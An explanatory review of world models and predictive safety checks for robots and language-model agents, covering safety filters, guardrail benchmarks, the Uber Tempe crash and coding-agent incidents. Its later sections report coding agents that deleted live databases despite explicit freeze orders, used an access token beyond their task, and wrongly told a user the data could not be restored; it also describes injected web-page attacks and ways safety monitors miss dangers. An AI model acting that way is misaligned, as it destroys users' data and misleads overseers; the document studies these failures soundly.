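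The radius shrinks and widens with the prediction error, up to a fixed maximum, so the filter rarely interferes when predictions are accurate and intervenes earlier as errors grow. In the slippery region, the prediction error rose as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. Three other versions of the car crashed, including one that relied on the ensemble's disagreement.

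They also simulated a robot arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. When they disturbed the model's timing or delayed its observations, their filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe, the filter based on ensemble disagreement, had fewer failures under those disturbances, but it often stalled before finishing the task.

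In 480 runs, a real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. The researchers replayed recorded movements, some of which would have missed the can, and counted how many failures each filter prevented. With normal observations, all the filters prevented many failures. With observations delayed by ten steps, or about two thirds of a second, the best competing filter prevented half as many as the researchers' own. Their filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but fast enough for the robot.

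The method's mathematical guarantee covers prediction errors, not accidents. With the settings for the real arm, the method guarantees that in at least 75% of runs, the error exceeds the radius on at most $45\%+17/T$ of the steps, where $T$ is the number of steps in the run. For a run of 170 steps, that limit is 55%. The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may stop being true once the filter starts changing the robot's behavior.

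Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter only reacts to prediction errors. In the slippery car experiment, these errors appeared while the car still had time to turn. The pavement robot may get no such warning, because a model that leaves out sliding predicts every step correctly until the robot slides.

### How much of the evidence reaches actual harm

Wang and colleagues' review covers work up to September 2026. For each result, it records how far the researchers followed the consequences:

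- Model: the predictions were wrong.
- Planning: the errors changed which plan looked best.
- Behavior: the agent's actions led to a collision, a violation or a near miss, in simulation or on a real machine.
- Operation: researchers studied monitoring, recovery or repeated updates over time.

Little of this evidence connects an error in a learned model to actual harm. Many studies stop at the first or second level, and those at the third often record a collision without the predictions and rejected plans that would show its cause. In one experiment with a real quadcopter, for example, researchers detected unexpected forces by comparing the model's predictions with what happened, but they did not test whether detection would come early enough to prevent a crash.

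Wang and colleagues found that none of the evaluation methods they examined measured the model's internal state, its ranking of alternative actions, physical harm, timely intervention and recovery from bad updates all under one definition of a hazard. They also found few experiments that measured both a model's confidence in dangerous situations and the risk of the plans chosen from its predictions. The case against particular simplifications therefore rests mostly on proofs and simulations.

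To close part of this gap, the review recommends running the same set of candidate plans through the learned model and through an independent simulator. If $\hat\tau$ is the plan the learned model prefers and $\tau^*$ is the best acceptable plan according to the simulator, the loss from relying on the learned model is

$$U_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau^*)-U_{\mathrm{ref}}(\hat\tau)$$

where $U_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the simulator's score for a plan. Testers would also count how many dangerous plans the learned model rated as safe. The comparison cannot reveal a safe plan that nobody included among the candidates, and the simulator has to be independent in more than name. If engineers built it from the same records as the learned model, both could lack the same hazard and agree on the same dangerous plan.

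## Experiments with language-model agents that predict consequences

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the same training can produce a world model. An agent's work can be recorded as a sequence of observations, actions and results, and a program trained to continue such sequences can learn both which action usually comes next and what usually follows from it. Further training on records of interactions improves the program's predictions of consequences. An agent can therefore get a written prediction of what a click would do before it clicks.

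### Planning by describing the next web page

WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built for agents that use websites, shows how this works. At each step:

1. A language model proposes several actions, such as clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into the search box.
2. The model filters out the actions that look irrelevant to the task.
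3. For each remaining action, it describes how the page would change.
4. It scores each described result as 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track, and 0 otherwise. The planner predicts and scores each action several times and averages the scores.
5. The agent takes the action with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again.

Websites have many actions that an agent cannot undo, such as submitting an order, so predicting results is safer than trying actions and going back. WebDreamer, using GPT-4o (a 2024 model) to make the predictions, completed 23.6% of tasks on a set of test websites, compared with 17.6% for an agent that did not plan. A tree search that tried actions on the sites themselves completed 26.2% but took about four times as long. On 100 tasks on live websites, where such a search is impractical, WebDreamer raised the success rate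 from 26% to 37%.

The planner leaves things out at several of these steps. If it discards the only safe action in the second step, it never predicts that action's result. In the third step, it describes changes to the page, but the harm may happen elsewhere. For example, an email to the wrong person produces the same "message sent" notice as an email to the right one.

The planner also looks only one step ahead, because this worked best. When Gu and colleagues tried two or three steps, the model generated convenient next actions that were not available on the predicted page. This made every option seem likely to succeed, so the options were harder to tell apart.

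Gu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million recorded interactions with websites. Another model wrote the training descriptions and was instructed to keep them high-level and skip trivial details. The researchers removed failed interactions and potentially harmful content from the data. This filtering makes sense for a model that helps complete tasks, but it gives the model fewer chances to learn how an action can go wrong.

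WebDreamer draws several predictions for each action, so an unlikely outcome can appear in some of them. Many agents do not do this. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) observed agents that had a simulator available but produced only one future and treated it as certain, which amounts to determinization.

Even when WebDreamer's predictions include a bad outcome, the agent can still choose the wrong action because its objective doesn't measure how bad the outcome is. Suppose clicking "Place order" completes the task in nine predictions out of ten, and in the tenth it orders a hundred copies. The nine successes score 1 each and the mistaken order scores 0, the same as a click on the wrong link, so the average is 0.9. Opening the basket to check the quantity first scores 0.5, so the agent places the order. It would check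 first only if the mistaken order appeared in more than half of the predictions.

### How far an agent can rely on the predictions

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested language models as simulators in five text-based environments, where the model predicted the new state after every action. With enough suitable training data, the models tracked the state consistently over long interactions, and agents that used them made safer decisions. These benefits depended on the complexity of the environment and on how well the training data covered the agents' behavior. As with MuZero, the predictions are therefore least reliable for unusual actions, where a warning would help an agent most.

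Qian and colleagues removed this problem by giving agents an exact copy of the environment to try out actions in. They tested nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, up to GPT-5, on four kinds of task, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. When the agents could choose whether to use the simulator, the average success rate fell for six models, stayed the same for one, and rose by only one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 improved more on the frozen lake, from 77% to 89%. Requiring agents to simulate before acting lowered the average success rate on every kind of task.

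Since the simulator was exact, a better world model would not have prevented these failures. The agents often planned repeatedly without making progress, or misread the results. In a separate test with questions about images, they mostly used a simulator to confirm a guess they had already made. If their request was vague or leading, the simulator could return a plausible picture that supported a wrong guess. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several competing possibilities and comparing them with what the agent observes.

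### A safety check that looks ahead

The agents in these tests used predictions to complete tasks, but other researchers use predictions to stop dangerous actions. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main version of Python, a programming language, to get some code running. This looks like a harmless upgrade, but it breaks other software that depends on the old version. A check that considers only the immediate effect would probably allow the change.

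SafePred gives a language model the current screen, the proposed action and a list of safety rules. The model describes the next screen, summarizes the likely long-term effects and names any rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is too high, SafePred blocks the action and explains why, and the agent revises both the action and its overall plan. The model summarizes the long-term effects without simulating each step in between, because errors would build up.

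Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm and WASP, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor. OS-Harm consists of ordinary computer tasks, such as editing documents and sending email. In WASP, attackers plant instructions on web pages to mislead the agent. Each cell shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the safety rules, then the percentage it completed.

| Safeguard | OS-Harm | WASP |
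|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 / 22.0 | 54.8 / 63.1 |
| General safety instructions | 95.0 / 16.0 | 77.4 / 54.8 |
| Specific safety rules in the instructions | 92.0 / 17.0 | 89.3 / 61.9 |
| HarmonyGuard, which judges the current action | 93.0 / 24.0 | 92.9 / 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 / 35.0 | 97.6 / 97.6 |

SafePred had the best results on both measures, but these results are little evidence of the value of looking far ahead. The largest gains were on WASP, where Chen and colleagues classify every risk as short-term. On the OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, the agent already followed the rules 93.2% of the time with no safeguard, and SafePred raised this to 100%. Judging from the percentages, there were 44 such tasks, so the whole improvement comes from three of them.

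The paper also appears to misreport SafePred's completion rate on these delayed-risk tasks. It lists 35%, the same as for OS-Harm as a whole. But the rate on the other OS-Harm tasks is 42.9%, so the rate on the delayed-risk tasks must be below 35%. The other figures imply about 25%, only slightly better than the 22.7% with no safeguard.

### Optional and enforced predictions

SafePred combines a prediction, a block and an explanation, so its overall results do not show which of them makes the agent safer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, a paper from November 2026, tested them more separately. They compared three degrees of reliance on prediction:

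- No prediction: the agent acts without a separate predictor.
- Optional: the agent can request a prediction and can ignore it.
- Enforced: the predictor checks proposed actions and can block them. The agent then has to propose something else, which the predictor checks again.

The experiments used two test environments. HarnessAudit has digital office tasks with rules about which tools and files an agent may use and where information may go. Its safety score starts at 100 and falls with each violation, and a separate score measures how much of the task the agent completed. IS-Bench has simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan, and checks for hazards both during the task and at the end. "Safe success" is the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks.

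Four models served as agents, and each made its own predictions. All four date from 2026, though OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. Each table cell shows results with no prediction, optional prediction and enforced prediction, in that order.

| Agent | Digital safety score | Digital completion score | Household safe success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
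| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

Enforced prediction raised all four agents' safety scores on digital tasks by 3 to 10 points. On household tasks, it clearly helped only Gemini-3.7-Flash, and safe success fell for the other three. It used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on household tasks.

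Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a prediction in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when predictions were available. The predictions cannot have caused this, so the drop must come from chance or the extra text in the agent's instructions. Without predictions, Qwen3.5-27B's digital safety score varied between 76.8 and 78.8 across three sets of runs.

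Optional prediction lowered Qwen3.5-27B's digital safety score by 3.4 to 5.9 points across the three predictors that Zhao and colleagues paired with it. One likely reason is false reassurance. In one run with optional prediction, an agent requested a prediction before filing a compliance report. The predictor found no personal data in the report and returned a risk of zero. The agent cited this score and filed the report, but the run broke another rule about access to a neighboring case. A prediction that omits a hazard can therefore be worse than none if the agent treats it as proof of safety.

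### Why an accurate predictor can miss most dangers

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictors separately, on recordings of earlier runs. They measured accuracy, which is the share of all judgments that were correct, and risk recall, which is the share of truly dangerous cases that the predictor flagged:

$$\text{risk recall}=\frac{\text{dangers flagged}}{\text{dangers flagged}+\text{dangers missed}}$$

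The two can differ greatly when danger is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are dangerous:

| Predictor | Dangers flagged | False alarms | Accuracy | Risk recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| Rarely warns | 15 | 10 | 95.5% | 30% |
| Often warns | 45 | 95 | 90% | 90% |

An engineer who chose by accuracy would pick the second predictor, which misses 35 of the 50 dangers. If a missed danger is weighted 100 and a false alarm 1, the second predictor's errors total 3,510, compared with 595 for the third. A predictor that never warns is only half a percentage point less accurate than the second.

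Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their tests of seven predictors. Many were fairly accurate overall but missed a large share of the dangers. The problem was especially clear in the household tasks when the predictor had only general safety advice or rules from other tasks. Giving it the rules for the current task could improve recall. The predictor therefore probably missed some dangers because it lacked the rule prohibiting an outcome, even if it could predict the outcome itself.

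A correct warning can also give the wrong reason. If a report contains private names and the predictor flags only its tone, the agent may change the tone and publish the names. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured how often the predictor identified at least one rule that the action broke. This rate was often low as well.

The predictors judged the proposed action and later actions in the same recording, up to the sixth action in digital tasks and the third in household tasks. For several predictors, recall fell sharply after the first action, even when accuracy stayed about the same. With Qwen3.5-27B on digital tasks, recall was lower for every later action than for the first, whichever rules and prediction method the researchers used. Simulating each step did not reliably help. With the full rules, it gave higher accuracy on the sixth action than predicting the danger directly, but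 lower recall.

Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, was an exception, as its recall stayed fairly stable on later actions when it predicted danger directly. In some household tests, recall also recovered at the later actions.

Part of the fall in recall may have little to do with foreseeing consequences. To judge the sixth action, a predictor has to guess what the agent will do in the five steps after the first, and the recording shows only one of the ways the run could have continued. If a proposed action has a 30% chance of leading to danger later, a warning about it will count as wrong in most recordings, even though it may be worth giving.

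### Replacing the predictions with irrelevant text

To find out why enforced prediction improved safety, Zhao and colleagues changed the feedback that agents received in the digital tasks. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contained several folders. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

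The replacement kept the predictor's original judgment of whether the action was risky, and the system still used that judgment to decide whether to block the action, so the result does not show that the predictions were useless. It suggests that blocking some of Qwen3.5-27B's actions made it safer, even without an explanation of why they were blocked. The explanation mainly helped the model find another way to complete the task.

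In another version, they reversed the judgment, so the system blocked actions the predictor classified as safe and allowed those it classified as dangerous. They also tried each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and based the feedback on what happened. The table shows safety and completion scores.

| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini-3.7-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
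| No prediction | 76.8 / 83.6 | 69.5 / 88.1 | 64.4 / 85.7 |
| Normal prediction, enforced | 85.1 / 82.4 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| Reversed prediction, enforced | 90.1 / 13.7 | 100.0 / 4.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 |
| Sandbox result, enforced | 84.7 / 78.3 | 82.4 / 89.7 | 73.8 / 78.6 |

Reversing the predictions produced the highest safety scores, because the agents got very little done and had few chances to break a rule. Normal predictions may also improve safety partly because agents get less done. Zhao and colleagues did not test a system that blocks the same share of actions at random, which would have been a useful comparison.

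Gemini-3.7-Flash seems to have made more use of the content than the other two agents did. Unrelated text lowered both its safety and completion scores, while the sandbox results raised its safety score by 10 points without reducing completion. The sandbox helped the other two agents no more than ordinary predictions did. All three agents still committed violations, because the sandbox shows only what a single action does, and a later action can still cause harm.

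### Training a predictor to recognize danger

The predictors in SafePred and in Zhao and colleagues' main tests are general language models that write their predictions as text. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) developed *DreamGuard*, a much smaller world model trained specifically to recognize danger. It compresses the history of a run into a set of numbers, predicts how a proposed action would change them, and calculates two risk scores. One estimates whether the action is dangerous in itself, and the other whether the run is heading toward danger.

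To train the second score, Lin and colleagues label the steps before a dangerous action. A step that comes $n$ steps earlier, up to a fixed limit, gets the target value

$$y=e^{-(n-1)/\rho}$$

where $\rho$ controls how quickly the value falls. With $\rho=3$, the target is 1 for the step just before the dangerous action and 0.37 for the step four steps before it. The system combines the scores over several steps, so a series of weak signals can trigger a warning. This matters when an agent finds a confidential file, moves it to another folder and later creates a public link, because only the last step looks dangerous on its own.

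Lin and colleagues compared DreamGuard with six other safeguards on four sets of recorded runs. The table shows the percentage of dangerous runs that each system flagged, then the percentage of safe runs that it flagged by mistake. TRACES is another system that tracks how risk develops over a run.

| Test set | DreamGuard | TRACES | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3 / 3.7 | 96.3 / 33.3 | 37.0 / 44.4 |
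| AgentDojo | 76.9 / 29.4 | 35.0 / 20.0 | 33.5 / 5.1 |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2 / 13.6 | 16.2 / 21.8 | 37.5 / 1.2 |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2 / 9.8 | 72.8 / 36.1 | 14.7 / 30.8 |

DreamGuard did best on SafetyDrift, but it had trained on other runs from the same collection. On the other three sets, it missed about a quarter of the dangerous runs. Its warning thresholds also came from SafetyDrift. They produced few false alarms there but flagged 29.4% of safe runs on AgentDojo. AgentDoG-1.5, which mainly judges the current action, flagged almost as many of AgentDojo's dangerous runs as DreamGuard did (76.6%), with fewer false alarms (19.6%).

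SafePred's low scores in Lin and colleagues' test do not directly contradict the 99% in Chen and colleagues' test. The 99% includes the 87% of tasks in which the agent would have followed the rules anyway, and it counts cases where SafePred's advice led the agent to a better plan. Lin and colleagues measured only whether SafePred recognized danger in finished recordings. Their test is more informative for an engineer who needs to know how many dangers a system misses.

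One of DreamGuard's control tests supports the idea that a model can predict well on average and still lose information about danger. Without the training on danger labels, the share of dangerous runs it flagged on ASSE-Security fell from 77.2% to 64.1%, and the share it flagged before the first dangerous step fell from 34.8% to 9.8%. With GPT-5.1 as the working agent, the complete system had a safety rate of 72.9% and kept 90.4% of the agent's usefulness. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred, which is fast enough to check every action.

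Other systems try to make predictions more useful for safety. ProbGuard, which Poskitt, Wei and Sun (2025) built with a colleague, sorts recorded situations into a limited number of states and learns the probability of moving from one to another. It can therefore assign some probability to an unlikely path to danger, as long as the recorded runs contain the steps along it. *JANUS* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to forecast what may happen later in a run and rewards forecasts that help it judge safety correctly.

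### Capable planners that choose dangerous plans

Language models also plan for robots. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on tasks such as putting down a knife when a child is nearby. Putting the knife on the table or in a drawer would achieve the goal, but only the drawer is safe. The models received a formal description of the situation, including the child's location, and of what each action does, but not the rules that defined which actions were dangerous.

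The main test used 1,044 difficult tasks. A plan was feasible if it achieved the goal, and safe if it also triggered none of the hidden danger rules. Safety precision is the share of feasible plans that were safe. It ranged from 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81.4% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting among the five most capable planners, which produced feasible plans for more than 90% of tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to find a feasible plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but produced dangerous plans for more than 28%. Zhang and colleagues accessed the commercial models in November 2025, and the developers have since released newer ones, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

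Better planning did not bring a similar improvement in avoiding danger. Zhang and colleagues also measured "safety intention", the share of all plans that avoided danger, including plans that would not have worked. Among the 18 open models they tested, a tenfold increase in size went with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in feasible plans but only 4.5 points in safety intention. From Llama's 3-billion-parameter version to its 405-billion-parameter version, feasible plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, and safety intention from 41.4% to 52.0%. The share of tasks completed safely was close to the product of the two measures:

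$$\text{safe completion}\approx\text{feasibility}\times\text{safety intention}$$

So larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

A plan that does nothing also counts as avoiding danger, which could make weak models look safer than they are. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 plans by hand and agreed with the automatic label in every case. This problem hardly matters for the best planners, because nearly all their plans achieve the goal.

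Unlike the pruning in earlier sections, these failures don't involve unlikely outcomes, because each action in the test has one certain result. The description of the action omits the harmful result, so the model has to infer it from facts such as the child's location. If the model leaves the knife on the table, either it failed to make that inference and the danger is missing from its world model, or it inferred the danger but weighed it wrongly.

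The test scores only the plan, which is not enough to show which of these two explanations is right. Some results suggest that models did not recognize the danger. They had more trouble with social harms, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service, than with physical ones, even though plans for the social tasks were shorter on average. Adding irrelevant actions to the task descriptions lowered GPT-5-mini's safety by 22.9 points, though the model still found feasible plans nearly every time. Models also did worse when the safe plan needed more extra steps, but this could be because they overlooked the danger or because they noticed it and preferred the shorter plan.

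In one of Zhao and colleagues' household tests, the agent failed the safety check even though the predictor had identified the danger. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The predictor blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first, but the simulator did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor included the live strip in its prediction but rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the agent poured the water. A more complete world model would not have helped, because the prediction already included the danger.

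Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by asking each model to predict the consequences of its plan and comparing the prediction with its choice. They could also run the same tasks with the danger rules included. If the dangerous plans mostly disappeared, the models had probably failed to foresee the harm, and better predictions could prevent it. If the models still chose dangerous plans, the designers would need to change the objective or block the actions.

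## Investigations of failures in deployed systems

After a real accident, investigators have to work from whatever the system recorded, because they can't rerun the decision many times with one part of the model changed. Good records can establish how events unfolded and that the planner's model lacked the hazard that caused the harm. They can't show how often such omissions cause accidents, and they rarely show whether a fuller model would have prevented the one under investigation.

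Collecting more cases doesn't show how often agents fail. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker involved. Calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks agents carried out over the same period and the number of accidents that went unreported.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software, with a human operator behind the wheel, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

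The software first classified each object it detected, then predicted its possible paths from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class. Four rules mattered that night:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane.
- An object that the software could not identify, which it labeled "other", got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.
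- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no goal of crossing. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.
- Whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored all its earlier positions.

The woman was walking from left to right across the car's path. The table shows how the software interpreted her.

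| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
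| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The sensors detected the pedestrian about 350 feet away, but the software planned no change of course for the next four seconds. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was crossing. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her as if she were stationary. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved too far into the lane for the car to steer around her.

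Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make it brake violently. During that second the software rechecked the hazard and the operator could take over, but no alarm sounded. By the end of that second, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The software sounded an alarm and began a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

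A rough calculation shows how much the braking rules mattered. When the software recognized the emergency, the car was about 22 meters away and traveling at 43 mph, or 19.3 meters per second. If it had immediately braked at the software's maximum of 7 m/s², its speed at impact would have been about

$$\sqrt{19.3^2-2\times 7\times 22.4}\approx 7.7\ \text{m/s}$$

which is 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Under that limit, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, even without the one-second wait.

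### Which faults were in the world model

The missing goal of crossing was a safety blind spot created by simplification, because people at Uber knew of the hazard. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber's training prepared them for it. Treating every unidentified object as stationary was also a simplification, much like determinization. Discarding past positions is a less clear case because it removed data about the past rather than limiting which future events the software could represent. It still belongs with the other two because it affected the predicted path, and therefore the car's decisions.

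The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, which was a fault of perception. Because of that fault, it would not have applied the goal of crossing to her even if Uber had added crossing to the list of pedestrian goals.

From 1.2 seconds before impact, the software correctly predicted a collision, so the delay and weak response that followed were faults of braking policy. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its emergency braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

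The last layer was human supervision. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, according to the NTSB. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier and rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown operators using their phones.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The probable cause statement does not mention the world model, which the NTSB addressed in a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed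 the known limits of its software, including the software's failure to classify the pedestrian and predict her path.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to consider that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, and to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed. It removed the one-second wait and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It also let braking force build up four times as fast and kept Volvo's system on. Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It reported no increase in false alarms without the wait, but it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25.

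Uber then simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. But it included several changes, among them a new way of combining sensor data, so the simulation does not show that a fuller world model would have been enough. To find out, Uber would have had to rerun the original software with a single change, which is the kind of test Ma and colleagues propose. Keeping the woman's past positions might have been enough, since the software could have done this without recognizing her as a pedestrian.

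The frequency of such crashes is also hard to estimate from a single case. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and one death in that many trips is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one in 9,000 to one in two million. There was also little warning in the earlier records. Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves over the previous 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The city's records for that stretch of road listed no pedestrian injuries in ten years.

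### Coding agents that deleted live data

The Tempe car recorded its predictions several times a second. Recent accidents with language-model agents are harder to explain because the public accounts contain no such record.

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr says the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. At the time, Replit used the same database for previewing, testing and live use, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported, and SaaStr had not realized this.

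The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked, according to posts that LatestLY reproduced. Replit had already documented publicly that restoring an earlier version also reversed database changes, The Stack pointed out. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", TechTarget reported. The agent's claim about the restore is the clearest wrong prediction in the case, but it concerned the recovery and came after the deletion. The claim was too pessimistic, and SaaStr could have lost the data if Lemkin had believed it.

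In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane gives a detailed first-hand account of a second case, from April 2026. Crane is the founder of PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental companies. He writes that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When the agent found that some login credentials did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

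To do this, the agent searched for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. With a single command, the agent erased the live database and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy and began reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway later reported that the company had recovered all the data.

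### What the agents predicted before they acted

Neither Crane nor SaaStr presents any record of what the agent expected before it ran the command. When the damage was already known, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. If that is accurate, the agent's world model omitted the loss of live data, and this omission was a safety blind spot. But a language model asked to explain an action can produce a plausible answer whether or not it describes what led to the action.

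Other explanations fit just as well. The agent may have made no prediction, or it may have recognized some risk and still preferred to finish the task. It had also received a rule against destructive commands, which should have stopped it whatever it predicted, so the main failure may be that it ignored instructions. The Replit case is ambiguous in the same way, and the instruction there was even more explicit. In both cases, the agent had permissions that its task did not require, and without them a wrong prediction would not have harmed live data. As with AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol, the outcome alone does not show which explanation is right.

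Developers could collect better evidence by having agents log the result they expect from each destructive command before running it. They could also recreate the situation in a harmless copy and test whether the agent still deletes the volume when told that the volume holds live data.

A third case looks more like a faulty world model, but the evidence for it is weaker. In September 2026 a developer reported that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a test environment containing junctions, links that look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, so it deleted the live files they pointed to. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* notes that the story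 comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

Incident databases can introduce errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an international register, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got the data back. Anyone who relied on this entry to estimate the harm from agents would overestimate the harm in this case.

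### Safeguards that work without foresight

Several safeguards would have limited the damage whatever the agents predicted.

| Safeguard | How it limits harm | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases for testing and live use | The agent cannot reach live data | Someone leaves live credentials where the agent can find them |
| Narrow access tokens | A token for web addresses cannot delete data | The agent finds a more powerful token |
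| Approval by a person | Nothing happens until someone agrees | The person approves without checking |
| Delayed deletion | The owner can cancel for a fixed period | Nobody notices in time |
| Backups stored elsewhere | The owner can restore the data | The latest backup is old |

The first two make the harmful action impossible. Delayed deletion and backups leave it possible but keep it from being a dead end.

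They also combine well with predictive checks, because the two tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose a check recognizes 75% of dangerous deletions, roughly what DreamGuard achieved on unfamiliar test sets, and owners notice 95% of them in time to cancel. If the two kinds of failure are independent, $0.25\times 0.05$, or about 1.3%, of dangerous deletions become permanent. A second predictor might help much less, because both predictors could miss the same cases, as the models in an ensemble can.

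Requiring a person's approval means relying on that person's foresight instead of the agent's. Uber's design relied on its operator in the same way, and the NTSB cites extensive research showing that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially reliable ones. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may not read the next one. Crane also says the agent must not be able to complete the confirmation itself, and suggests approval through a separate channel such as a text message.

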